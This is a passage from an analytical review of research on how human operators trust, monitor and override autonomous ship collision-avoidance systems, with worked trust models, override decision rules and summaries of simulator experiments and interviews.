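Here the operator needs 6 × 4 = 24 successes to return to the earlier level of trust. An operator whose trust had been 0.95 would need 19 × 4 = 76, and one whose trust had been 0.50 would need only 4. So the operators who trusted the system most take longest to regain that trust. At four encounters per watch, 24 successes take six watches and 76 take nineteen.

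The second failure lowers trust by only 0.07, less than half as much as the first, because the record is longer. But the recovery again takes 24 successes. An experimenter who measured only the drop would conclude that the operator had become less sensitive to failures, while one who timed the recovery would see no change.

In the model, the order of successes and failures does not affect final trust, because only the running totals count. If the failure comes before the ten successes, trust falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and then climbs to 0.67, the same value it reaches when the failure comes last. The model is consistent with Poornikoo and colleagues' view that an early failure reduces trust more at the time, since the drop is 0.25 at the very start and 0.07 after 50 successes. But in the model an early failure lowers final trust no more than a late one does. An experiment could test this by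 giving two groups the same number of successes and failures, with the failures early for one group and late for the other, and comparing their final ratings.

The model also adapts very slowly to change because old successes and failures never drop out of its totals. If a software update breaks the collision avoidance after the operator has seen 100 successes in a row, the weights above mean that predicted trust falls to 0.50 only after 25 consecutive failures. A sensible officer would stop trusting the system after two or three. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the system's ability is constant, which is reasonable for an hour in a laboratory but not for navigation software that its maker keeps updating.

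They also assume that each task ends in a clear success or failure and that the person learns the result at once. Encounters at sea are less clear-cut. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the turn to port avoided the collision, so the Beta model would count it as a success and predict higher trust, yet participants trusted the ship less afterward. Failing to detect a vessel and turning unnecessarily would each count as one failure, although the first can sink a ship and the second usually delays it by a few minutes. Sometimes the operator never learns whether the ship made the right decision, because nobody can say for certain whether the other ship would have given way.

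### Three kinds of user

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with drones. The 39 participants, whose average age was 24, steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. An automatic detector helped them with the photographs and was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials. The participants rated their trust after each of the 100 trials.

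To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 participants. They then adjusted these using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had to remove their other inputs, such as whether the person intervened, so that all three models used only the detector's record. For most participants, the estimated failure weight was larger than the success weight.

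The error of 0.072 may be low largely because of the regular ratings. The error fell to 0.059 with a fresh rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Most people's ratings also settled after a while, so repeating the last known rating might have predicted them quite well. Guo and Yang did not include that method as a comparison.

They then sorted the participants into three groups according to how badly the model predicted them and how low their trust was on average:

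- **Bayesian decision makers** changed their trust in line with the detector's record and settled down over time, as the model expects.
- **Oscillators** gave ratings that swung widely.
- **Disbelievers** reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the detector did.

The label "oscillator" mostly applies to people the model fails to predict. Their trust may have been volatile, or they may have reacted to something other than the detector's record, such as their own score. They may also have moved the slider carelessly. In a remote operation centre, these causes would call for different responses.

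Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups among 130 new participants who used a less accurate detector, which was right in 62 to 70 per cent of trials. This is decent evidence that the groups are not a quirk of one sample, although the task was nearly the same and the participants were again young adults, not seafarers. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking the photographs, so people's reported trust was related to how they behaved.

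Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's group from questionnaires participants completed beforehand. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect little of the technology. Oscillators tended to be more extraverted. Using seven such traits, a decision tree classified 70 per cent of people correctly. A shipping company should not select operators this way, because the tree would misclassify many applicants and there is no evidence that it would work on master mariners.

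### Predictable trust and calibrated trust

A good fit between model and ratings shows that trust follows the record in a regular way. It does not show whether trust is at the right level, because the error measures the distance between the model's prediction and the person's rating, not the system's real quality. For example, the ratings of someone who rates their trust in a 90 per cent reliable detector at 0.05 on every trial are very easy to predict, even though that trust is badly calibrated.

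The model itself shows how regular trust can end up at the wrong level. If the system succeeds with probability r, trust settles in the long run at

(r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

This equals r only if the two weights are equal. With a weight of 1 for successes and 4 for failures, an operator's trust ends up at 0.96 for a system with a 99 per cent success rate, 0.83 for one with a 95 per cent rate, and 0.50 for one with an 80 per cent rate. More experience does not close the gap between trust and the success rate. The name "Bayesian decision maker" is therefore a little misleading. A textbook Bayesian estimating the success rate would add 1 for each success and 1 for each failure, but most of Guo and Yang's participants gave failures more weight than that.

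Whether this counts as distrust depends on what operators mean by their ratings, which a slider alone doesn't show. If 0.83 is an estimate of how often the system works, it is too low. But if it expresses willingness to depend on the system, giving failures extra weight may be sensible, since a collision does far more harm than an unneeded override.

A single number also lacks what Lee and See call resolution. In Chung and Yang's 62 per cent condition, the detector gave 44 danger alerts, of which only 8 were correct, and 56 all-clear signals, of which 54 were correct. The right response was to check nearly every alert and believe nearly every all-clear. No single level of trust in the detector fits both signals, and a rating of exactly 0.62 would have been too high for the alerts and too low for the all-clears. Navigation software could easily have a similar profile, with many warnings about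 harmless traffic and very few missed ships, or the reverse. An operator who remembered only a general impression of the record would not know which.

### What operators of uncrewed vessels report

People who have supervised uncrewed vessels describe learning more from a vessel's record than a count of its successes and failures. Lynch (2025) interviewed eleven people for *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton. Seven had operated uncrewed vessels, and the other four knew about their development, trials or certification. Lynch asked them to imagine an uncrewed vessel surveying a coast under supervision from a remote operation centre, and to say when they would trust it, when they would not, and what could repair lost trust.

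Lynch then sorted the answers into 28 categories and counted the mentions. Seven categories stood out:

| Category | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Display indications | 83 |
| System monitoring | 80 |
| Technological conditions | 75 |
| Situation assessment | 59 |
| Artefacts (equipment such as cameras and charts) | 59 |
| Direct past experience | 46 |
| Navigation | 43 |

Direct past experience, meaning participants' own experience with uncrewed and conventional vessels, ranks sixth. The ranking is weak evidence of its importance. Several prompts were specifically about information, which encouraged participants to talk about displays, and Lynch notes that people find it harder to put their background knowledge into words than to describe what is on a screen. The sorting also depended partly on judgement. Two raters initially agreed on 66 per cent of a sample, and direct past experience was among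 the categories they disagreed on.

The content of the answers is more useful than the counts. One participant, who had never experienced a fault, trusted the vessel because there had been no reason not to. Others had gained trust by using uncrewed vessels in varied conditions. One described how trust might grow within a single job. If the second survey line matched earlier information, confidence would be good, and the participant would probably be happy after the next turn and the start of the third line. Trust grows far faster here than in the Beta example above, probably because each line gives the operator a lot of evidence that can be checked. Several participants had also gained trust by operating the vessel within sight, where they could see how it reacted to the weather.

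Failures reduced trust, and some were serious. Participants had lost contact with their vessels, which sometimes led to collisions with navigation buoys. One participant lost a great deal of trust in a vessel after trouble with its thruster and communication link kept recurring at random intervals and no one could explain it. Another expected that after an unexplained drift off course, "You're gonna be watching it a bit more closely" for the rest of the job. This matches the changed monitoring in Poornikoo and colleagues' experiment.

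A failure's effect on trust seems to depend heavily on whether the operator can explain it. One participant knew that their boat's antenna sometimes lost its line of sight to the satellite in a swell, which delayed data and could make the boat stop and hold its position. An operator who knows this can expect the problem in rough seas and keep trusting the boat in calm ones. An operator who can't explain a fault doesn't know when to expect it, so the doubt spreads. When the system that receives other ships' positions failed on one vessel, its operator began to doubt the rest of the navigation information too. In the Beta model, both faults would add the same amount to β.

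To rebuild trust after a failure, Lynch recommends giving operators time and an explanation of why it happened. One participant suggested going back to small trials and working up again to full operations. This would also avoid the trap described earlier, because the operator would see the system succeed again at low risk.

Most of these accounts concern links, sensors and engines on survey vessels. Few concern collision avoidance, which participants doubted because situations at sea vary so much. The accounts are also memories and expectations, and nobody compared the participants' trust with how often their vessels failed, so the interviews cannot show whether the trust was calibrated.

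### Seafarers and a system with no record

Most seafarers have no such experience with autonomous ships. Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* describes a survey of bridge officers on Norwegian ships who had great trust in their autopilots but did not believe that autonomous ships would make shipping safer. Familiarity is one likely explanation, as officers have watched autopilots work for thousands of hours. But an autopilot also does a much simpler task and does not threaten officers' jobs. The officers with the strongest professional commitment and pride had the least confidence that automation would improve safety, so the record probably explains only part of the difference in trust.

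*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey completed by 66 students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants imagined themselves as master on the bridge, not as remote operators. Each saw still images of a simple encounter and then of a crowded, ambiguous one, first without help and then with advice from an AI "maritime assistant". The researchers had made up the advice, and it was always correct.

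The participants filled in a shortened version of Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust questionnaire after each encounter. They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on statements that it deserved trust. Trust did not differ significantly between the two encounters (p = 0.936), and Jirak and colleagues describe it as stable. This is unsurprising because the assistant never made a mistake and the participants never saw how either encounter ended, so they had almost no record to learn from.

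Neither age nor time at sea made a significant difference to trust, though age came close in the crowded encounter (p = 0.062). Each age group had only ten to nineteen people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, its results do not support the common assumption that older seafarers trust automation less.

The written comments were less neutral than the ratings. Participants thought the assistant could help young officers gain confidence, but worried that it would fail when its sensors did, and that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. Without that skill, officers would find it harder to learn from the software's record, because they need to know what a good manoeuvre looks like to tell a success from a failure. Someone who learned navigation mainly by watching the software might count its late turns as successes.

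## Deciding whether to override a proposed manoeuvre

In a Norwegian experiment, seven navigators saw how a ship planned to avoid the traffic around it and could take over if they disagreed, whereas Song and colleagues' seafarers could only watch and rate. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) reported what the navigators thought of the system. Madsen and Brandsæter published a longer analysis in 2024 that scored every decision as right or wrong. The two papers describe the participants slightly differently, but the simulator, fjord, display and numbers match, so they almost certainly cover the same runs.

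### Eight encounters in Storfjorden

All eight scenarios took place in a stretch of Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway, where the fjord is three to four nautical miles wide. Ferries cross it northbound and southbound, leaving every 30 minutes. The participants' ship, a manoeuvrable 80-metre container feeder, sailed across the ferry route. The researchers chose challenging scenarios from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings. In several, the real ships had deviated from the COLREGs.

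The participants were final-year deck-officer students with at least two years at sea. They worked on a full-size simulated ship's bridge with a 120-degree view, radar, an autopilot and two electronic charts, rather than at a shore console. Madsen and colleagues told them to imagine that they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships, and that they knew where each ship was but not what was happening around it. Even so, the bridge may have given them a better view than a remote operator would have.

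Each run went as follows:

1. The participant received a notification that the ship was entering a difficult situation, and went to the bridge.
2. One of the charts showed the original route and the planned deviation, a dotted red line through a series of waypoints. In some scenarios, the plan was to hold course and speed.
3. For one to two minutes the ship took no avoiding action, while the participant compared the plan with the traffic.
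4. The autopilot then followed the plan, unless the participant had taken control.

The length of the pause was a compromise. An earlier notification would give the operator more time, but the software would have to predict the traffic further ahead, leading to more false alarms and missed problems. Because the autopilot acts by default, a participant who was still undecided when the time ran out also counted as having relied on the system.

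An experienced navigator, not navigation software, had drawn up the eight plans in advance, though the participants did not know this. The navigator had made four of the plans worse than they needed to be. Three independent experts assessed the manoeuvres and decided which ones needed intervention. In scenario 1, for example, the ship had to give way to a northbound ferry on its starboard side, while another vessel to port had to give way to the ship. The plan took the ship behind the ferry, as the COLREGs require, so the right decision was not to intervene.

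The researchers' method excludes any scenario on which the experts disagree, which makes the scoring unambiguous but removes the encounters in which a remote operator would have most reason to hesitate. The consequences of a wrong decision are less clear. The 2024 analysis describes some of the plans as dangerous, whereas Madsen and colleagues write that none of the four poor plans would have led to a collision. The miss rate therefore measures how often participants accepted a poor manoeuvre, not how often ships would collide.

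### As many interventions as needed, in the wrong places

Over the 56 runs, there were as many hits (needed interventions made in time) as cases of correct reliance, and as many misses as false alarms. Pooled sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were therefore identical. Hits and misses together are the runs that needed an intervention, so the equal counts also mean that half of the runs needed one and half did not. That makes four scenarios of each kind, which agrees with Madsen and colleagues' count of four poor plans.

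The same equations show that the participants intervened H + F times, which equals H + M, or 28. As a group, they stepped in exactly as often as they should have, but this doesn't show that their reliance was well calibrated, because at least seven of the 28 interventions were unneeded. Five of the seven participants took over needlessly in scenario 5, and the one whom the researchers call candidate 1 did so in three scenarios, at least two of which were not scenario 5. At least seven false alarms imply at least seven misses, so the common score was at most 21/28, or 0.75.

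All seven participants correctly took over in scenario 8. In the other three scenarios that needed an intervention, they let a poor plan run in at least 7 of 21 cases.

| | Interventions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Candidate 4 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 or 0.5 | 0.75 or 1 | 0.5 or 0.75 |
| All seven | 28 of 56 | 0.75 at most | 0.75 at most | 0.75 at most |
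| Always intervening | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never intervening | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Candidate 1 caught all four poor plans but also overrode three of the four good ones. The perfect sensitivity is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who took over every time would have differed in only one decision. Candidate 4 intervened only twice, so at least two of the four poor plans got through. The intervention in scenario 8 was needed, but the other may not have been, so the table gives two possible values.

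Each participant faced only four scenarios of each kind, so one different decision changes a person's sensitivity or specificity by 0.25. The scores are too coarse to rank the seven participants, but they do support the finding that people with similar training can differ widely in how readily they take over from the same system.

Candidate 1's readiness to override may also have been reasonable, because the system was wrong in half the scenarios. Under the decision rule from the crossing example, an operator who knows that error rate but cannot judge a plan should override whenever a missed failure would be worse than an unneeded override. The same readiness would be a poor policy for a system that errs once in a hundred encounters. The participants had never worked with the system and had eight encounters to learn how often it was wrong. The researchers accept that the results might change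 with practice.

### When the override creates the danger

Scenario 5 had the lowest accuracy of the eight, 0.29, with only two of the seven participants leaving the good plan alone. In this encounter, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship even though it had the right to hold its course. *Safe and efficient maneuvering of a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship* (a 2022 article) mentions efficiency and courtesy among the reasons mariners do this. An officer who expects the ferry to hold its course will predict the wrong position for it a few minutes later. That may be why a sound plan looked wrong to the other five participants, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

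Two of the five unneeded interventions ended in a close-quarters situation. In interviews afterwards, the participants involved were unaware of this and believed they had understood the traffic and acted adequately.

Discussions of human oversight often treat an unneeded override as a small cost, such as a few minutes' delay or some extra fuel. The decision rule made the same assumption. To relax it, let q be the probability that an unneeded override itself causes a collision. With L again the loss from a collision and k the ordinary cost of an unneeded override, overriding is the better bet when

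p × L > (1 − p) × (k + q × L)

If a collision is again 99 times as bad as an ordinary unneeded override, a q of 5 per cent raises the threshold for overriding from 1 per cent to 5.7 per cent. The operator should then not override a system that has a 5 per cent chance of failing. So the right amount of reliance depends on both the software and the operator's skill at taking over at short notice.

Two runs are too few to estimate q, and a close-quarters situation is not a collision. The participants also had at most two minutes to take in a scene they had not been following. But remote operators who supervise several ships will often be in the same position, and these participants did not notice their mistake. An operator who doesn't know an override went badly will not be more careful next time.

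### Taking over without distrust

Several participants who intervened unnecessarily said they wanted the ship to carry out the proposed manoeuvre as quickly as possible. The system had shown them a reasonable turn but would not start it for another minute or so. The fastest intervention came after 15 seconds. In the questionnaire from Madsen and colleagues, two of the seven also said the system should start its manoeuvres sooner.

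Intervening to carry out the proposed manoeuvre sooner is good seamanship, since every minute of delay reduces clearance. Yet the scoring counts it as a false alarm, just as if the participant had rejected the plan. The usual label for that outcome, disuse, fits badly because these participants agreed with the system and only wanted it to act earlier.

Some of the 2024 analysis's low specificity must therefore reflect impatience. The published scores do not show how much, because they do not separate participants who steered the proposed route early from those who steered a different one. Future experimenters could easily distinguish the two groups by comparing the track after each takeover with the planned track. The researchers also suggest letting the operator approve a plan so that the ship carries it out at once. An approval button would shorten the delay and give researchers a record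 of explicit agreement, which they cannot get from an operator who does nothing.

Distrust may still explain some of the quick interventions, as the researchers suspect. They also suggest that participants who rarely intervened may have relied on the system too much. The intervention counts alone are not enough to confirm either explanation. Candidate 4, for example, may have found two minutes too short to think of a better option.

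### Feeling that one understands the plan

After the runs, Madsen and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood the reasoning behind the system's suggestions. The ratings varied widely, from 21 to 78 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a mean of 59. The researchers found no clear sign that participants who felt they understood less intervened more often or made worse decisions.

With seven participants, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. Each participant also gave a single rating for all eight scenarios, which is weak evidence of whether they understood each plan. The result is best taken as a warning about self-reports. It fits with the two close-quarters situations that nobody noticed. It also fits with the questionnaire, in which two of the seven said that none of the system's suggestions had been misleading, although half of the plans were poor.

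The participants could reconstruct the system's reasoning in simple encounters. If one ship approaches from starboard and the chart shows a turn to starboard, the system must have detected the ship and classed the encounter as one where it has to give way. With several ships around, the same line on the chart can have more than one explanation. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the participants thought the plan was to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The plan was actually to pass behind the first and only then turn to port, to leave more room for the second. Five of the seven said plans were much harder to follow when more than one other ship was involved.

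The plan in that scenario was one of the four poor ones, so anyone who overrode it is scored as correct. But a participant who took over because the ship seemed about to cross ahead of both vessels would have been right by accident, and the same misreading of a good plan would cause a false alarm. Sensitivity therefore includes some correct decisions that operators could not have justified. Interviewing participants straight after each run would be one way to find out how many.

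The researchers conclude that participants managed well in simple scenarios and worse in complex ones. The contrast between scenarios 5 and 8 is large, but the eight scenarios differ in many ways besides complexity, including whether the plan was good. Madsen, Brandsæter and van de Merwe later tested displays that show more of the system's reasoning (*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*).

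### When most plans are good

Half of the plans in the experiment were poor, far too many for software used at sea. This proportion does not change how sensitivity and specificity are calculated, but it greatly affects how likely a plan is to be poor when an operator intervenes.

Let n be the share of notified encounters in which an intervention is needed. The share of all interventions that are needed ones is then

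n × sensitivity / (n × sensitivity + (1 − n) × (1 − specificity))

Medical statisticians call the equivalent figure for a diagnostic test its positive predictive value. The table below applies the formula to 10,000 notified encounters, for an operator whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7. That is slightly below the highest value the Norwegian group could have reached.

| Encounters needing an intervention | Needed interventions made | Needed interventions missed | Unneeded interventions | Share of interventions that were needed |
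|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 300 | 2,700 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 30 | 2,970 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 3 | 2,997 | 0.2% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row, but seven in ten of their interventions are justified in the simulator, compared with about one in 43 on a ship whose software errs in one notified encounter in a hundred. It is easy to overlook how common errors are when judging an intervention, and doctors and patients make the same mistake with diseases when they interpret test results. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that is positive for about 86 per cent of men who have the disease. A positive result does not mean that a man almost certainly has cancer, although the 86 per cent figure makes that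 conclusion tempting.

For a ship, the important comparison is between the 70 poor plans the operator corrects and the 2,970 good ones the operator interrupts. If more than about 2.4 per cent of the interruptions (70 in 2,970) created a situation as bad as the ones the operator prevents, the ship would be safer unsupervised. In scenario 5, two of the five unneeded interventions led to a close-quarters situation. That encounter was unusually confusing, and the rate is surely far lower in ordinary traffic, but it would only have to exceed about 2.4 per cent for supervision to make the ship less safe.

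Raising specificity helps most. If one plan in a hundred is poor, this operator's specificity would have to reach about 0.993 for half of the interventions to be necessary, which means interrupting only 7 in every 1,000 good plans. An approval button could easily achieve part of this, because operators who only want to start sooner would no longer need to take over.

The table assumes that the operator behaves in the same way however rare poor plans are. That is a fair approximation for a laboratory test, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable when a disease becomes rarer. But in studies in which people look for a target in a picture, such as a weapon in a scanned bag, they miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence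 effect*, cite studies in which miss rates rose from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. The participants could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one, so false alarms usually fell as misses rose. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists professional radiologists, airport screeners and drivers who have to notice hazards on the road among those affected.

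If remote operators react in the same way, their sensitivity will be lower at sea than in the simulator and their specificity higher. Suppose, for example, that sensitivity falls to 0.5 and specificity rises to 0.95 when one plan in a hundred is poor. Over 10,000 notified encounters, the operator would interrupt 495 good plans instead of 2,970, and 9 per cent of interventions would be needed. But the operator would miss 50 poor plans instead of 30.

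It is uncertain whether the effect carries over from searching pictures to judging a planned route. The effect also seems to depend on feedback. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. A remote operator would get such feedback only on the plans they allowed to proceed, since an overridden plan is never carried out.

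A direct test would repeat the Storfjorden experiment with, say, one poor plan in 20. This would be expensive because it would take 560 runs instead of 56 to collect the same 28 runs with a poor plan.

### Pressure not to intervene

Employers and contracts can also change how readily operators step in. Norway's road authority planned to introduce highly automated ferries, monitored from shore, on the Lavik–Oppedal route from autumn 2026. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, the contract requires the ferry company to log every manual override and sets penalties of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner for missing its automation targets. From 2027, at least 10 per cent of departures must run without human intervention, and there must be five consecutive days on which all departures do so. By 2034, the requirements rise to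 80 per cent and 20 days.

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, who studies bridge officers' trust in automation at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, expects crews to act when the danger is plain but worries that the prospect of a penalty could make an operator wait in ambiguous cases. The Storfjorden scores suggest that such cases will be common. An operator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, who receives one notification per departure and supervises software that errs once in a hundred encounters, would intervene in about 30 per cent of departures, and the ferry would miss the 2034 target.

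The company could close the gap with better training, clearer displays or an approval button that does not count as an override. Operators could also close it by taking over less often. But an operator who becomes more reluctant to take over without getting better at judging plans will miss more of the poor ones, and the targets do not distinguish needed overrides from unneeded ones.

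## How the display affects trust and reliance

A clearer display might reduce unneeded overrides without making operators reluctant to step in. In Lynch's interviews, operators of uncrewed vessels mentioned display indications more often than anything else. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies, hold that trust is easier to calibrate when the display is more transparent, meaning that it shows more of what the system has detected, what it plans and why. Several experiments have changed what a ship's supervisor sees, but most can show only whether people understood more or trusted more, not whether they trusted the right plans.

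### Raising trust and calibrating it

Suppose a company tests two new displays, A and B, against its existing one. Operators see a mix of good and poor plans on each display and rate their trust in every plan from 0 to 100 before learning how it turns out. They override any plan they rate below 55. The ratings in the table are invented. The last two columns assume that individual ratings follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 20.

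| Display | Average trust in good plans | Average trust in poor plans | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 60 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A | 75 | 65 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| B | 75 | 35 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Display A raises trust by 15 points whether the plan is good or poor. With it, operators interrupt fewer good plans, but they let through 69 per cent of the poor ones, up from 40 per cent. Display B raises trust in good plans by 15 points and lowers trust in poor plans by 15, so both scores improve.

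A display helps operators tell good plans from poor ones only if it widens the gap between the two averages:

change in the gap = (rise in trust when the system is right) − (rise in trust when it is wrong)

The gap between trust in good plans and trust in poor plans changes by 0 with display A and by 15 − (−15) = 30 with display B. Mean trust doesn't show this difference. If half the plans are poor, mean trust is 55 on the existing display, 70 on A and 55 on B. An experimenter who compared only the means would recommend A and conclude that B had no effect. If the experiment included only good plans, A and B would appear equally effective, with trust at 75 on each.

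A uniform rise in trust can sometimes be beneficial. If only one plan in a hundred is poor, operators using display A would make about 2,400 fewer unneeded interruptions over 10,000 encounters than with the existing display, but would accept about 29 more poor plans. That is a gain if more than about 1.2 per cent of the avoided interruptions would have created a situation as bad as one caused by a poor plan. But the company could get much the same result by telling operators to intervene less. Display A would not make them better at judging plans, since sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.15 with it and 1.20 with the existing display.

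An experiment can distinguish a display like A from one like B only if it compares at least two displays, includes both good and poor plans, and records a rating or decision for each plan.

### A dotted line on a second chart

The Storfjorden experiment by Madsen and colleagues included four good plans and four poor ones. The display showed each plan only as a dotted line on the chart, without reasons, because the researchers wanted to see whether the traffic alone would make the plan understandable. After all eight scenarios, the seven participants marked their opinions on lines that ran, for example, from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

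| Participant | Reliable | Trustworthy | Comfortable relying on it for critical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 66 | 68 |
| 2 | 82 | 71 | 75 |
| 3 | 19 | 32 | 19 |
| 4 | 98 | 70 | 45 |
| 5 | 62 | 53 | 31 |
| 6 | 47 | 51 | 51 |
| 7 | 49 | 64 | 16 |
| Mean | 61 | 58 | 44 |

Each rating covers the good and poor plans together, like mean trust in the invented example, so it cannot show whether a participant trusted the good plans more. A reliability mark of 61 also does not mean that the participants thought 61 per cent of the plans were good. Even so, participant 4's mark of 98 is surprising for a system that was wrong half the time. This participant may have called the system reliable because even the poor plans would have avoided collisions.

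Four of the seven participants were less willing to rely on the system for critical decisions than their trustworthiness scores suggest. Participant 7, for example, gave it 64 for trustworthiness but only 16 for critical decisions. Participants 1, 2 and 6 gave nearly the same score for both. A display that raised the trustworthiness score might therefore leave reliance unchanged in a dangerous encounter. Madsen and colleagues had expected low scores for critical decisions because the plans were poor, and were surprised that the mean was as high as 44.

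Participants who found the system's reasoning easier to follow also tended to find it more trustworthy (a correlation of about 0.66 in the published ratings). With only seven participants, the pattern could easily be due to chance, and those who felt they understood more did not clearly make better decisions.

All seven participants wanted a function that fast-forwards the situation to show the outcome of the manoeuvre. Four wanted to see which COLREGs rules the system had applied, three wanted to see which ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority. These additions could affect calibration in very different ways. Marking every ship the system had taken into account would lower operators' trust when the system had missed one. A fast-forward that ran on the system's own data would leave out the missed ship and show a safe passage.

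In their 2025 follow-up, Madsen and colleagues tested displays with labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured satisfaction and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. Participants preferred the additions that helped them look ahead, but the additions did not improve all three parts of situation awareness equally. Madsen and colleagues also observed "a tendency toward passive decision-making". If this means navigators followed the system more readily, display A would produce the same pattern.

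### Showing the system's reasoning

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the ship experiments on transparency, in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

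An earlier article, *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), describes how they built such displays in layers. The basic layer shows the autonomous ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps and whether the plan is to give way. A further layer marks the ships the system classifies as dangerous or relevant and shows where the autonomous ship has room to manoeuvre. The fullest version adds every object the system has detected and the state of its sensors.

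Greater transparency improved situation awareness without raising mental workload. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, raised workload and slowed people down, but transparency cancelled its effect on one part of situation awareness, understanding what the system was doing. This is encouraging because most of the Storfjorden participants struggled to follow plans that involved more than one other ship.

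The experiment did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether transparency raised, lowered or calibrated it. The article lists situation awareness, workload and task performance as its measures, and the research questions in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, cover the same three. The experiment did not measure reliance either, because the navigators interpreted the system's information rather than supervising a ship they could take over. The 2023 article also excludes technical failures from the traffic situations and mentions no deliberately poor plans.

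Someone who understands a plan better will plausibly be quicker to see what is wrong with it, and evidence from other fields supports this. In a 2023 presentation, van de Merwe quoted an earlier review that found a "promising effect" of transparency on performance when people respond to a system's proposals. But a navigator can also understand a faulty plan well and still accept it, especially if the fault lies in something the display does not show.

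The experiment also found that navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical uses. The extra time matters ashore. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues in which operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Having 20 seconds instead of 60 to respond affected how takeovers went, and a lack of decision support made matters worse. Operators with little time seem to need help from the display but may not have time to read an explanation.

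### A television, a curved screen and a headset

A display can also change trust without adding any information about the system. In *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*, Gregor (2023) had 39 people monitor the same kind of voyage on three increasingly immersive displays: a large television, a curved projection screen, and a virtual-reality headset. Each participant used all three, and Gregor varied the order between groups.

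In a simulated shore control centre, participants monitored an autonomous container ship as it crossed the Davis Strait among icebergs with the help of three uncrewed boats and a drone. They could switch between seven cameras and consult a chart of the vessels' positions and planned paths, but they did not steer. Every two minutes, three times per display, they answered a question about the situation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system to navigate safely at that moment.

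Mean trust was highest with the television, but Gregor's overall tests found no significant effect of the display on trust. Some comparisons between pairs of displays were significant, notably between the television and the curved screen, but they are weak evidence. Gregor compared three pairs in each of six overlapping versions of the data, such as everyone, only the people who played video games, and everyone except outliers. With 18 comparisons, one or two significant results could easily occur by chance. The difference between the television and the curved screen was significant in only two versions, which share most of their participants.

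Even a solid difference in trust between the displays would have been hard to interpret, because Gregor did not measure how well the system avoided ice and compare the ratings with it. Gregor had predicted that more immersion would lower trust to a moderate, better-calibrated level, and suggests that the curved screen is probably preferable because trust there was lowest and closest to moderate, reasoning that participants could sensibly assume some risk of hitting ice. The software was the same on all three displays and kept about 100 metres from ice it detected. If it was very safe, the higher ratings for the television were more accurate.

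With the curved screen and the headset, participants who found the display easier to use also tended to trust the ship more. How easy a display is to use has little to do with whether the software can steer round an iceberg, so participants may have partly been trusting the screen instead of the navigation system. Gregor warns that a very usable interface could lead to too much trust.

Trust also rose with the number of correct answers per second on these two displays, whereas Gregor had expected people who knew more to trust less. If the ship navigated well throughout, the best-informed people should have trusted it most. But participants who reported a heavier workload also trusted the ship less on all three displays, so some people may have found the whole task easier and rated everything more favourably.

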